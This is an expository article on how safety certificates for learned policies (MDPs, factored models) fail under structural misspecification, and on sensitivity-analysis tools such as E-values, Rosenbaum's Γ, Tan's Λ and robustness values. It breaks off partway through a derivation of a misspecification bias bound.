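# How safety certificates for learned policies fail when their structural assumptions are wrong

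## What is a safety certificate for a learned policy, and what does it assume?

A safety certificate for a learned policy is a proved or statistical statement that the policy will keep harm within a stated bound, provided that certain assumptions hold. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and a learned policy is one that an algorithm has derived from data. Engineers train such policies to fly drones, drive cars and run the batteries on wind farms. Nobody can test a policy in every situation it will meet, so a certificate relies on assumptions to extend conclusions from limited data to other situations. Many of these assumptions are structural, meaning that they concern what depends on what. For example, a certificate may assume that two faults occur independently, or that no unrecorded influence shaped the data. A mismatch between the assumed structure and the true one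 is called a misspecification.

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward or cost for each step. A policy maps each state to an action. To compare policies, analysts add up the rewards or costs over time, giving later ones less weight. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward or cost t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a harm ten steps away has about 35 percent of the weight of the same harm now. A safety bound can limit either the expected discounted cost or the probability of ever entering a forbidden state.

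An MDP already makes the structural assumption that, given the present state, the next state does not depend on the past. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey that first appeared in 1999, note that this is a property of the model and not of the system. If the last five states matter, the modeller can combine them into one larger state, but the model then has many more states.

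### The form of a certificate

Most certificates for learned policies guarantee that, if assumptions A hold, the policy meets bound S with probability at least 1 − δ. In safe policy improvement, for example, an algorithm must produce a better policy from records of an old one, without further trials. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) defines the guarantee for this setting as a probability of at least 1 − δ that the new policy performs at most a tolerance ζ worse than the old one. A developer may cite such a result in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

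The probability 1 − δ refers to the draw of the data. If the analyst repeatedly collected fresh records in the same way, the procedure would yield a false bound in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions. The probability δ of a false bound is easy to confuse with the probability that the policy does harm, which belongs in S. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) distinguishes the two. Its certificate has a risk ε that the policy falls short of its promised performance in a newly drawn environment, and a separate probability η that the sampled data led the analyst to a wrong value of ε.

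Control theorists use the term more narrowly. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety certificate as a function h of the system's state such that every state with h ≥ 0 satisfies the safety constraint, and from every such state some sequence of controls keeps h ≥ 0. In the paper's basic setting, the dynamics are deterministic and given, so no δ appears. The certificate still depends on assumptions, because if the given dynamics are wrong, the proof is valid but describes a different system.

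In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) write the general relation between model and real system as an implication: if the model has the property, and the assumptions correctly link the model to the real system and its surroundings, then the real system has the property. The mathematics establishes that the model has the property, but not that the assumptions are correct, which depends on the real system and its surroundings.

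### Sampling error and structural error

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a road every night. Its policy can handle ice or fog alone, but on a night with both, the robot cannot stop in time and hits something. The operator will accept a collision on at most 1 percent of nights. A road authority's records show ice on 5 percent of nights, and a weather station's separate records show fog on 5 percent.

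Two variables are independent when the probability of every combination of their values is the product of the separate probabilities, so that P(ice, fog) = P(ice) × P(fog). An analyst who assumes independence multiplies 0.05 by 0.05 and gets 0.25 percent of nights, well inside the limit. The observed frequencies may differ from the true ones by chance, so the analyst adds a margin to each. If the nights are independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) after n nights. With probability at least 1 − δ, both true frequencies are below the raised figures, and the product of the raised figures is the certified bound.

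Now suppose that ice and fog have a common cause. One night in ten is cold. On a cold night ice forms with probability one half and fog, separately, with probability one half; on other nights neither occurs. Each still turns up on 5 percent of nights, but they coincide on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 percent of nights, ten times the analyst's figure. With δ = 0.05, and observed frequencies of exactly 5 percent, the certificate develops like this:

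| Nights recorded | Certified bound on harm | True frequency of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.86% | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.29% | 2.5% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.25% | 2.5% |

The allowance for luck covers sampling error and shrinks towards zero as the number of nights grows. The gap between 0.25 and 2.5 percent is structural error, which would not shrink even with ten million nights. With only 100 nights, the allowance happens to be wide enough to cover the structural error too, so the bound is true, though useless to the operator. More data of the same kind shrinks the allowance until it no longer covers that error, and the certificate becomes false.

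A smaller δ doesn't help either, because δ accounts only for luck in which nights were sampled. Reducing it from 0.05 to 0.0001 takes just 2.7 times as many nights, approximately, for the same allowance, so a certificate can state very high confidence with relatively little extra data.

The same split appears for MDPs in a theorem from *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024). The paper treats a world that only roughly divides into separate parts as if it divided exactly, and bounds the error in the estimated long-run values by ε plus a "model misspecification bias". Quadrupling the number of samples halves ε but leaves the bias unchanged.

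### Conditional independence, factorization and distance

Ice and fog in the example are dependent overall but independent among cold nights, because each occurs on half of those nights and both occur on a quarter. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third when they are independent at each fixed value of the third. The analyst can use this to get the right answer if the records include the temperature; otherwise, the cold is a hidden common cause.

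Factorization means writing a joint probability as a product of smaller pieces, each involving only a few variables. Some factorizations need no assumption. For example, P(ice, fog) = P(ice) × P(fog | ice), where P(fog | ice) is the probability of fog on an icy night, and the same rule holds for any two variables. Replacing P(fog | ice) with P(fog) assumes that ice and fog are independent, and here it changes the value from 50 percent to 5 percent.

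Statisticians often measure how wrong a factorization is by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For ice and fog, that event is "both or neither", which has probability 95 percent in truth and 90.5 percent under independence, so the distance is 0.045. This measure is useful for safety because, as *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (Lin, 2022) states, the distance is at most ε exactly when the average of every quantity between 0 and 1 differs by at most ε between the two distributions. An analyst who somehow knew the distance could add 4.5 percentage points to the 0.25 percent and certify 4.75 percent as a valid upper bound.

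Total variation distance measures absolute differences in probability, which is a serious limitation when the harm is rare. If the certified bound on the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, a total variation distance of only 0.001 raises that bound about a thousandfold.

### Why certificates assume structure

The analyst could have avoided the problem by counting the nights with both ice and fog. Two yes-or-no variables have only four combinations, so a few years of joint records would have been enough. But n variables with k values each have k^n combinations. Learning an arbitrary distribution over them to within total variation distance ε takes on the order of k^n/ε² samples, whatever the method. If the variables are independent, about nk/ε² samples are enough. For twenty yes-or-no variables and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 420 million samples for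 an arbitrary distribution and 16,000 for independent variables.

Lin also shows that an analyst who tallies the combinations needs on the order of k^n/ε² samples even when the variables are independent. Independence reduces the data needed only if the analyst assumes it, estimating each variable separately and multiplying the results. That multiplication is the step that produced the error in the ice and fog example.

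Computation grows in the same way. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, an office robot can be in any of five locations, a laboratory has five degrees of tidiness, and there are four yes-or-no features, such as whether mail has arrived. This gives 400 states, so each action needs a table of 160,000 transition probabilities. Ten more yes-or-no features would raise this to 409,600 states and about 168 billion entries per action. Without some assumption about which features affect which, nobody could fill in such a table, let alone plan with it.

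### Where the assumptions enter

Certificates assume structure in four places: the environment's dynamics, the logging of the data, the test runs and the safeguards.

The main device for the dynamics is the factored MDP, whose state has several components, each changing independently of the others given a few parent variables. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) uses the example of a computer network in which a machine's chance of failing depends only on its own condition and that of the machines connected to it. The paper's certificate has the common form and assumes that the factorization is correct. A heat wave in the server room would violate that assumption, because each machine's chance of failing would also depend on the room's temperature.

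Logged data come from an earlier decision-maker, often a person, who may have acted on information that nobody recorded. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) covers the case where a hidden variable affects both the logged action and what happens next. Because the new policy cannot see that variable, outcomes under it will occur with different frequencies from those in the log. Many methods assume that no such variable exists, whereas Jing and Nakahira allow for one but still assume that, given the visible state, it is independent of everything earlier. For example, a pedestrian who has intended to cross for the last five seconds violates this assumption unless the visible state captures that intention.

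A certificate based on test runs usually assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the data doesn't change their joint distribution. For example, a theorem in *Certify, Then Select* (2026) about a robot avoiding a moving hazard requires that the calibration and deployment episodes be exchangeable and that the hazard not react to the robot. People do react, though, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. In that case, the safe miles already driven no longer support a claim about future miles.

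The same paper gives the standard calculation for redundant safeguards. If each of two components fails at a rate of at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Two detectors that each miss one malicious input in a thousand would then let through one in a million. Without independence, they could let through as many as one in a thousand.

### What a false assumption does to the bound

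When an assumption behind a guarantee is false, the bound may still hold or it may fail. Li and colleagues argue that the guarantee should not be trusted in that case, which is sound advice for someone who knows only that an assumption is false.

The certificate can be void. For example, nothing supports the analyst's 0.25 percent once ice and fog may be dependent in some unknown way. The policy may still be safe, but the certificate is no longer a reason to think so. The analyst can still use whatever can be derived without the assumption. The robot cannot meet ice and fog together more often than it meets ice, so 5 percent remains as a bound, but that is over the limit.

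A bound can also remain true but be too cautious. If fog came only on mild nights, the two would never coincide, and 0.25 percent would overstate the harm. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes a more systematic case. A Mars rover communicates over two unreliable channels, whose reliability determines the chance of success at every position. The standard method ignores this link, puts a separate confidence interval around each transition probability, and plans for the worst value in every interval at once. The intervals allow some combinations of values that could never occur together, but they also include the true combination, so the guarantee holds and is only looser than necessary.

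Both analysts ignored a dependence, but the one who used separate intervals kept the guarantee. Separate intervals enlarge the set of possible worlds that the certificate covers, which makes it less precise. The other analyst lost the guarantee because multiplying the two frequencies restricts the set to worlds where ice and fog are independent, which excluded the true world.

Some bounds fall between these cases and weaken by a computable amount when the assumption is wrong. If we could show that the true joint distribution of ice and fog lies within 0.005 of the product distribution in total variation distance, the bound would rise from 0.25 to 0.75 percent and the robot would still pass. The misspecification bias of Lu and colleagues, a similar correction for MDPs, multiplies the mismatch in the transition probabilities by γ/(1 − γ)². This factor is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99,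 so a small mismatch per step can produce a large correction when outcomes far in the future matter. All such corrections need a figure for the size of the violation, which the original data may not contain. If ice and fog are recorded separately, each on 5 percent of nights, they could coincide on anywhere from none of the nights to 5 percent of them.

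## How do statisticians report how much violation a conclusion can bear?

An analyst who cannot measure a violation can still calculate how large it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Epidemiologists first did this in the dispute over smoking. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that Doll and Hill found in 1950 that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, after adjusting for many recorded variables. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected in 1957 that a hidden gene might lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Epidemiologists call such a hidden common cause an unmeasured confounder. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted in 2009), asked how strong this confounder would have to be to explain the smokers' higher risk.

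Suppose that smoking has no effect on cancer, and that carriers of the gene have k times the cancer risk of other people. A share f₁ of smokers and a smaller share f₀ of non-smokers carry it. If a non-carrier's risk is r, the average risk among smokers is r(1 − f₁) + rkf₁, or r[1 + f₁(k − 1)], and the same formula with f₀ gives the risk among non-smokers. Dividing the first by the second gives the risk ratio that a study would observe:

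RR = [1 + f₁(k − 1)] / [1 + f₀(k − 1)]

The numerator is at most k and the denominator is at least 1, so RR cannot exceed k. It also cannot exceed f₁/f₀, because RR ≤ f₁/f₀ simplifies to f₀ + f₀f₁(k − 1) ≤ f₁ + f₀f₁(k − 1), which is true whenever f₀ ≤ f₁.

To produce a ratio of 9, then, the gene would have to raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold and be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. It also couldn't be very common among non-smokers, because if 20 percent of them carried it, 180 percent of smokers would have to. Fisher's objection had become a claim about two ratios, which biologists could judge. *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) quotes the 1959 conclusion that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

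### The E-value

Cornfield's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A gene that met both at exactly 9 could produce a risk ratio of no more than 4.8. Ding and VanderWeele derive the combined limit in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015). For a gene that is g times as common among smokers, the formula for RR is largest when every smoker carries it, so that f₁ = 1 and f₀ = 1/g. This gives

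B = kg / (k + g − 1)

The same limit holds for any number of hidden variables of any kind if k and g are defined more broadly. Here k is the largest ratio of risks between any two levels of the hidden variables, and g is the largest ratio by which any one level is more common among treated people than among untreated people. Dividing the observed risk ratio by B gives the lowest true ratio compatible with confounding of that strength.

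In *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, VanderWeele and Ding (2017) apply this bound to a study of infant deaths from respiratory infection. Formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die as breastfed ones (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 8.7), but the investigators had not adjusted for the mothers' smoking. If smoking raised the risk of death fourfold and was twice as common among mothers who did not breastfeed, it could have inflated the ratio by a factor of at most B = 8/5 = 1.6, so the true ratio would be at least 3.9/1.6, or about 2.4.

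An analyst who picks k and g can pick values that make the result look robust. VanderWeele and Ding therefore set both equal to a single number E and ask when B reaches the observed ratio. Solving E²/(2E − 1) = RR gives the E-value:

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For RR = 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. A hidden variable with risk ratios of 3.4 for both the treatment and the outcome could just account for an observed doubling of risk. If one link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. A treatment that appears to halve the risk has the same E-value, because the analyst first inverts any ratio below 1. In the infant study, the E-value is 7.26 for the estimate and 3.0 for the lower end of the confidence interval. For a later smoking study with a risk ratio of 10.73, it is about 21, roughly twice the strength that Cornfield's conditions require.

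E-values and p-values can rank evidence differently. In VanderWeele and Ding's examples, the association between breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia has a p-value below 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8. For breastfeeding and ovarian cancer, the p-value is 0.006 and the E-value is 3.4. The leukaemia data leave less doubt that an association exists, but a fairly weak hidden cause could explain it. More data would reduce the p-values but leave the E-values of the estimates roughly unchanged.

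### Rosenbaum's Γ and Tan's Λ

Two other methods limit only how much people's chances of receiving the treatment could differ. They put no limit on how strongly the hidden variable affects the outcome. Both use odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.

Rosenbaum (2004), in *Design Sensitivity in Observational Studies*, assumes that two people with the same recorded characteristics differ in their odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ. In a randomised experiment, Γ = 1. If an analyst pairs each treated person with a matching untreated person, Γ = 1 means that both were equally likely to be the treated one. With a larger Γ, the probability of being the treated one can be as high as Γ/(1 + Γ) for one member of the pair.

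In a hypothetical study, exactly one person fell ill in each of 100 pairs, and in 80 of those pairs it was the treated person. If the treatment has no effect and Γ = 1, this is like getting 80 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which practically never happens. At Γ = 2, the probability of heads could be as high as 2/3, but the chance of 80 or more heads would still be under 1 percent. At Γ = 3, the probability of heads could be 3/4, which raises that chance to about 15 percent, so a hidden bias of this size is a believable explanation. By the usual 5 percent standard, the finding remains significant up to Γ ≈ 2.6. Rosenbaum gives a limit of 6 for a study of heavy smoking and lung cancer, and 1.3 for one of coffee and heart attacks.

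With 10,000 pairs and the same 80 percent share, the finding would hold up to about Γ = 3.8. No number of pairs could raise that value above 4, because at Γ = 4 the coin comes up heads 80 percent of the time. Rosenbaum calls this large-sample limit the design sensitivity and shows that a better study design can raise it. In one of his calculations, measuring three outcomes instead of one raises it from 2.82 to 3.48.

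Tan (2006), in *A Distributional Approach for Causal Inference Using Propensity Scores*, introduced what statisticians now call the marginal sensitivity model. It assumes that a person's odds of treatment given the recorded variables would change by at most a factor of Λ if we also knew the outcome that the person would have under a particular treatment. Setting Λ = 1 means assuming no hidden common cause.

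Tan's example is a made-up population of older men, some of whom drink. Among high-income drinkers, 65 percent have headaches. Nobody can observe what share of high-income non-drinkers would have had headaches if they drank, but without a hidden common cause of drinking and headaches, that share would also be 65 percent. With Λ = 1.5, the share of these non-drinkers who would have avoided headaches could be up to 1.5 times as large as among the drinkers, 52.5 percent instead of 35, so as few as 47.5 percent would have had headaches.

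Tan repeats this calculation for each income group, and then for the drinkers if they had abstained. After adjustment for income, an estimated 70.0 percent of the men would have headaches if all drank and 58.3 percent if none did. At Λ = 1.5, the first figure could be as low as 64.5 percent and the second as high as 66.9 percent, so the apparent harm from drinking could disappear. The two bounds meet at Λ ≈ 1.4. The same calculation works for a learned policy if logged actions take the place of treatments.

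Readers can easily confuse Γ with Λ. Two people's odds may differ from their group's odds in opposite directions, so Λ = 1.5 allows them to differ from each other by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. Tan (2022), in *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding*, proves that in general a bound Λ implies Rosenbaum's bound with Γ = Λ², and a bound Γ implies the marginal bound with Λ = Γ. A claim that a result "survives a factor of 2" is therefore incomplete unless it names the model.

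### The robustness value

Many economists and political scientists work with linear regression, where risk ratios and odds are less natural measures. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, measure a hidden variable by how much variation it explains. Let R_D be the share it explains of the variation in the treatment that the recorded variables leave over. Let R_Y be the corresponding share for the outcome, after the regression has also accounted for the treatment. The bias, as a fraction of the estimate, can then be as large as

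√(R_Y × R_D / (1 − R_D)) / f

where f is the estimate's t-statistic divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom. The robustness value is the common value of R_Y and R_D at which this fraction reaches 1, so that the bias accounts for the whole estimate. It equals ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

With a t-statistic of 4 and 400 degrees of freedom, f = 0.2 and the robustness value is 18 percent. A hidden variable that explained less than 18 percent of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome could not reduce the estimate to zero. In an extreme scenario that Cinelli and Hazlett also consider, the hidden variable explains all the remaining variation in the outcome, and would need to explain only 3.8 percent of the remaining variation in the treatment to reduce the estimate to zero. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026), which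 adapts the method to treatments assigned to whole groups, describes both figures as recommended additions to any regression table.

### Two assumptions at once

Each of these methods relaxes only the assumption that there is no hidden common cause, but many conclusions need several assumptions. Masten and Poirier relax two in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017, journal version 2020). The number c measures how far treatment depends on people's potential outcomes, and t measures departures from rank invariance, the assumption that someone who would do better than most people without the treatment would also do better than most with it. For each value of c, Masten and Poirier find the largest t at which the conclusion still holds. These points form the breakdown frontier, a curve that separates the combinations of c and t that the conclusion can bear from those it can't.

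Because analysts estimate this curve from a sample, Masten and Poirier also draw a lower confidence band. With a 95 percent band, in about 95 percent of samples, every combination below the band supports the conclusion.

The delivery robot shows why separate limits can mislead. Its analyst certified a harm of 0.25 percent of nights against a limit of 1 percent. If ice and fog each stay at 5 percent of nights, they can coincide on up to 0.75 percentage points more nights than independence implies without the harm exceeding that limit. If they stay independent, both can double in frequency. An excess of 0.6 points and a 50 percent rise in both frequencies are each within their own limit, but together they bring the harm to 1.16 percent, because 0.075 × 0.075 is 0.56 percent and the excess adds 0.6 points.

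### The common form and extreme bounds analysis

In all the methods, the analyst chooses a sensitivity parameter, a number that measures how far the assumption is violated, and works out the worst value the estimate could take at each level. The breakdown value is the smallest level at which the conclusion no longer follows.

| Method | What the parameter limits | No violation | Example of a breakdown value |
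|---|---|---|---|
| Γ | Ratio between two similar people's odds of treatment | 1 | 6 (heavy smoking and lung cancer) |
| Λ | Ratio between a person's odds and those estimated from the records | 1 | 1.4 (drinking and headaches) |
| E-value | Risk ratios of the hidden variable with treatment and outcome | 1 | 7.26 (infant feeding and death) |
| Robustness value | Shares of leftover variation in treatment and outcome | 0 | 18% (t-statistic of 4, 400 degrees of freedom) |
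| Breakdown frontier | Two different violations | 0 and 0 | A curve |

For the robot, a natural parameter is how many times more often ice and fog coincide than independence implies. The harm is 0.25 percent multiplied by this number, so the breakdown value is 4. The analyst could have calculated the breakdown value from the separate records, but not the true value, which was 10.

A breakdown value can mislead unless it is the smallest violation at which the conclusion fails in any way. Oster's delta compares the importance of omitted and recorded variables, and some economists report the value at which the estimated effect would be exactly zero. *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (2022) proves that whenever this value is large, a much smaller delta is enough to reverse the sign of the effect. The estimate can go from positive to negative without passing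 through zero because the bias can jump as delta grows.

In the 1980s, the economist Edward Leamer proposed a different check called extreme bounds analysis. In its common form, the analyst keeps the variable of interest in a regression, tries every combination of the other recorded variables as controls, and reports the highest and lowest estimates. If the two have opposite signs, the finding counts as fragile. This guards against researchers who choose whichever controls give the result they want. But it tests only variables in the data, so a finding could pass every combination and still be due to a gene that nobody recorded. The method also doesn't measure how large a violation is. One absurd choice of controls can make a finding count as fragile, and adding a variable to the pool can widen the range but never narrow it.

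### The dispute over E-values

The E-value became popular because it takes seconds to calculate from a published risk ratio. The paper that introduced it had been cited 1,431 times by September 2021, according to *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* (Sjölander and Greenland, 2022). *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* now teaches the E-value alongside the robustness value as a common tool.

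The E-value is only a transformation of the risk ratio, so it contains no information about which hidden variables exist or how strong they are. In *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) warn that calculating it automatically may give researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding, and that other biases can still undermine a result. They also argue that dozens of modest hidden variables could have a combined strength that would seem implausible for any one of them.

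The same three critics, Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, then surveyed how researchers use E-values in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (2020). They found 87 papers up to the end of 2018 that reported 516 E-values for original data. Only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding probably threatened a main conclusion, and only 19 compared their E-values with the strength of confounders expected in their field. The median E-value was 1.82 where researchers thought confounding unlikely to matter and 1.88 where they thought it likely. If the E-values had informed these judgements, the first median should have been clearly higher.

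Some papers apply a fixed cut-off. *Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, a study of cannabis and birth defects, cites a rule that E-values above 1.25 generally indicate a causal effect. A risk ratio of only about 1.04 gives an E-value of 1.25. The paper also gives 9 as the E-value for smoking and lung cancer, but 9 is Doll and Hill's risk ratio, and the corresponding E-value is about 17.5. A related study, *Geospatiotemporal and Causal Inferential Study of European Epidemiological Patterns*, dismisses hidden confounding because most of its lowest E-values are above 5, a range it calls moderate or high.

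VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that the survey documents misuse. They reply that the E-value's inventors deliberately gave no cut-offs, since what counts as large depends on the field and on which variables the study has already adjusted for. They recommend that researchers report an E-value for the confidence interval as well as the estimate. In the survey, 33 of the 87 papers gave E-values only for the estimate. They also recommend that researchers discuss specific variables that might be missing and compare the E-value with the measured strength of known variables.

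VanderWeele and Mathur also point out that 52 of 69 comparison papers without E-values did not discuss unmeasured confounding. This fairly answers the charge that E-values replace careful thought, because most of the comparison papers showed no sign of it. But they concede that researchers may report E-values mainly when the values are large, and they want journals to require some form of sensitivity analysis from everyone.

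They agree that even a large E-value gives little assurance when several strong confounders are missing. They think such data probably cannot answer the question anyway, and that the method is most useful when the concern is a single variable. Sjölander and Greenland doubt that the concern is often limited to one variable, and use records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to test what happens when more are missing. The records cover use of anti-inflammatory painkillers, later psychiatric diagnoses and 14 background variables. Sjölander and Greenland treat these 14 as the complete set of confounders, then pretend that some are missing.

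With all 14 variables missing, the observed risk ratio is 1.24 and the true ratio is 1.15, so the bias is only 7 percent. The E-value is 1.79, but the missing variables are far stronger on the same scale, with a largest ratio of 9.93 for the exposure and 261 for the outcome. These ratios are so large because they compare the most extreme combinations of all 14 variables, however rare. Putting them into the formula for B gives a lower bound of 0.13 on the true risk ratio, which is valid but almost useless. The bound rises above 1 only when the analysis adjusts for 11 of the variables, although adjusting for five is enough to bring the bias below 1 percent.

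Sjölander and Greenland conclude that a large E-value can create false optimism and a small one false pessimism. Readers become too optimistic when they imagine one ordinary hidden variable and underestimate what many can do together. They become too pessimistic because B assumes the worst possible distribution of the hidden variables. A violation smaller than the breakdown value cannot overturn the conclusion, but a larger one does not necessarily overturn it. In the Swedish data, the missing variables were well past the breakdown value, yet the painkillers were still associated with a higher risk after full adjustment.

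*Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) automates more of the process by having language models calculate E-values, interpret them and suggest plausible hidden confounders. The suggestions could be the most useful part, since only 34 of the 87 papers in the survey named a specific variable that might be missing.

### Benchmarking against measured variables

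To judge whether a breakdown value is reassuring, an analyst needs some idea of how large the violation is likely to be. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, notes that this usually requires direct judgements about the size of biases. Analysts often use benchmarking to help, which compares the hidden variable with recorded ones.

Suppose income is the strongest recorded variable in the regression with a robustness value of 18 percent. The analyst leaves income out and finds that it explains 5 percent of the remaining variation in the treatment and 8 percent in the outcome. The bias formula implies that a hidden variable as strong as income would remove at most 32 percent of the estimate, while one that explained three times those shares could remove all of it. The analyst can then report that the finding would survive a hidden variable as strong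 as income but perhaps not one three times as strong, which is much easier to discuss than a robustness value of 18 percent.

*Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) builds into the model the assumption that unmeasured confounding is at most a chosen multiple of measured confounding. Because the measured confounding is itself estimated, the final interval can account for its sampling error, which informal comparisons of the two usually ignore.

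The comparison also depends on how "as strong as" is defined. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out many ways to define the relative importance of recorded and omitted variables, each leading to a different robustness check. VanderWeele and Mathur note that a variable's association with the outcome can change with the other variables in the analysis and with the population, so a benchmark from an earlier study may not apply to a new one.

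The more basic problem is that hidden variables need not resemble recorded ones. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that the sensitivity analysis literature itself warns against assuming that bias from observed variables is informative about bias from unobserved ones. Researchers often record what they believe is important, which would make the hidden variables weaker than the benchmark, but they also record what is easy to collect. Suppose the robot's analyst had nightly counts of traffic, which have little to do with either ice or fog. Adjusting for traffic would barely change how often ice and fog seem to coincide, so a breakdown value of 4 would look very safe by comparison, even though the unrecorded cold had pushed the true figure to 10.

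## What happens when the environment does not split into independent parts?

The delivery robot's analyst multiplied two probabilities once. Planning with a factored MDP repeats that multiplication for every state and action, then chains the results over many steps. Schnitzer and colleagues write the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a as

T(s′ | s, a) = P(s′₁ | D₁(s, a)) × P(s′₂ | D₂(s, a)) × … × P(s′ₙ | Dₙ(s, a))

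Here s′ᵢ is the next value of component i, and Dᵢ(s, a) is its parents, the parts of the current state and action that influence it. The formula assumes that each component responds only to its parents and that, given the current state and action, the components change independently of one another.

### What the factorization buys

Suppose the computer network from the earlier example is a ring of 20 computers, each working or failed. The network has about a million states, so a full table would need about 1.1 trillion transition probabilities for each action. The product formula needs 160, eight for each computer, because a computer and its two neighbours can be in only eight combinations of states. The formula also makes better use of data, because every recorded step adds one observation for each of the 20 computers, even if no state of the whole network ever occurs twice in the records.

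Schnitzer and colleagues study robust factored MDPs, in which the planner knows only a range for each transition probability. Their method uses records of past transitions to compute a confidence interval for every probability. It divides β, the maximum allowed chance of any error, equally among the intervals. With β = 0.0001 and 160 intervals, each interval may miss its true value with probability at most 0.0001/160. The chance that at least one interval misses is no more than the sum of these chances, whether or not the misses are independent, so all the intervals contain their true values with probability at least 0.9999.

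The planner then looks for the policy with the best worst-case value over everything the intervals allow. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − β, this policy performs at least that well in the real environment from every starting state.

Using the factors greatly reduces the data needed. In an aircraft collision avoidance benchmark, with 1 − β set to 0.9999, Schnitzer and colleagues ran a standard method that ignores the factors on a million simulated trajectories. The factored method reached the same guaranteed performance with about 60,000 trajectories, while an older way of combining the factors' uncertainties needed 300,000.

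The certificate assumes that the environment factors into independent parts, so the 0.9999 figure applies only to the intervals. The product formula requires this independence, although the step that combines the intervals does not. The experiments could not have revealed a wrong factorization because the benchmark environments do factor.

### Correlated transitions and omitted dependence

Lu and colleagues split the error of a factorization into two parts. They define an intermediate product in which each component depends on everything in x, the present state and action, but the components still change independently. The error from correlated transitions is the difference between the true probability P(s′ | x) and this intermediate product. The error from omitted dependence is the difference between the intermediate product and the model's product.

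Their main example is a battery on a wind farm. The state consists of the wind power, the electricity price and the battery's charge, and the action is to charge or discharge. The factored model lets the wind power and the price each depend only on their own previous value, and the charge on its previous value and the action. In reality, the current wind power also weakly affects the next price, but the model omits this effect. Transitions would also be correlated if, say, a storm between two steps both raised the wind power and moved the price. Letting each variable depend on more of the previous state would not remove the error from ignoring this correlation, because the storm was not yet part of that state.

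A model that omits a link between components can mispredict a component's failure rate when a new policy replaces the one that produced the data. Suppose that a computer in the ring fails with probability 1 percent while its neighbour works and 20 percent while its neighbour is down, and that the neighbour was down in 5 percent of the recorded steps. A model without this link would learn the average, 1.95 percent, which is right for the old policy. If a new policy repairs computers less often and leaves the neighbour down half of the time, the true figure rises to 10.5 percent, but the model still predicts 1.95 percent. If the model's only error is to ignore correlations between transitions, each component's own probabilities stay right under every policy, and only the probabilities of their combinations are wrong.

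The estimate can also depend on how the engineer samples. To save data, Lu and colleagues' algorithm holds the variables outside a component's parents at fixed default values while it samples that component. If the default in the ring is a working neighbour, the learned estimate is 1 percent instead of 1.95 percent. The paper's definition of the error accounts for this by taking the worst case over all choices of default values.

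A wrong factorization can still be useful. With 60,000 data points, about as many as a wind farm collects in a year, the factored model reduced costs by 19.3 percent compared with an unfactored model. Lu and colleagues also simulated an environment with four interacting components and modelled it as four parts, two parts or one. With few samples, the four-part model had the smallest error, but its error soon stopped falling. The two-part model did best with a moderate number of samples, and the undivided model did best with many. This is an ordinary trade-off for average performance, but a certificate's bound has to include the error that remains.

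### The misspecification bias

Lu and colleagues bound the lasting error in the estimated values by

γΔ_P/(1 − γ)² + Δ_R/(1 − γ)

where Δ_P measures the mismatch in the transition probabilities and Δ_R is the largest error in the reward for a single step. The bound follows in a few lines if Δ_P is a total variation distance. Let d be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the true distribution of the next state and the modelled one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ).

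Take a policy, and let G be the largest gap, over all states, between its true value and the value that the model predicts. In any one state, the gap has three sources:

- The immediate reward is wrong by at most Δ_R.
- The model misjudges the value of the next state by at most G, which the discount reduces to γG.
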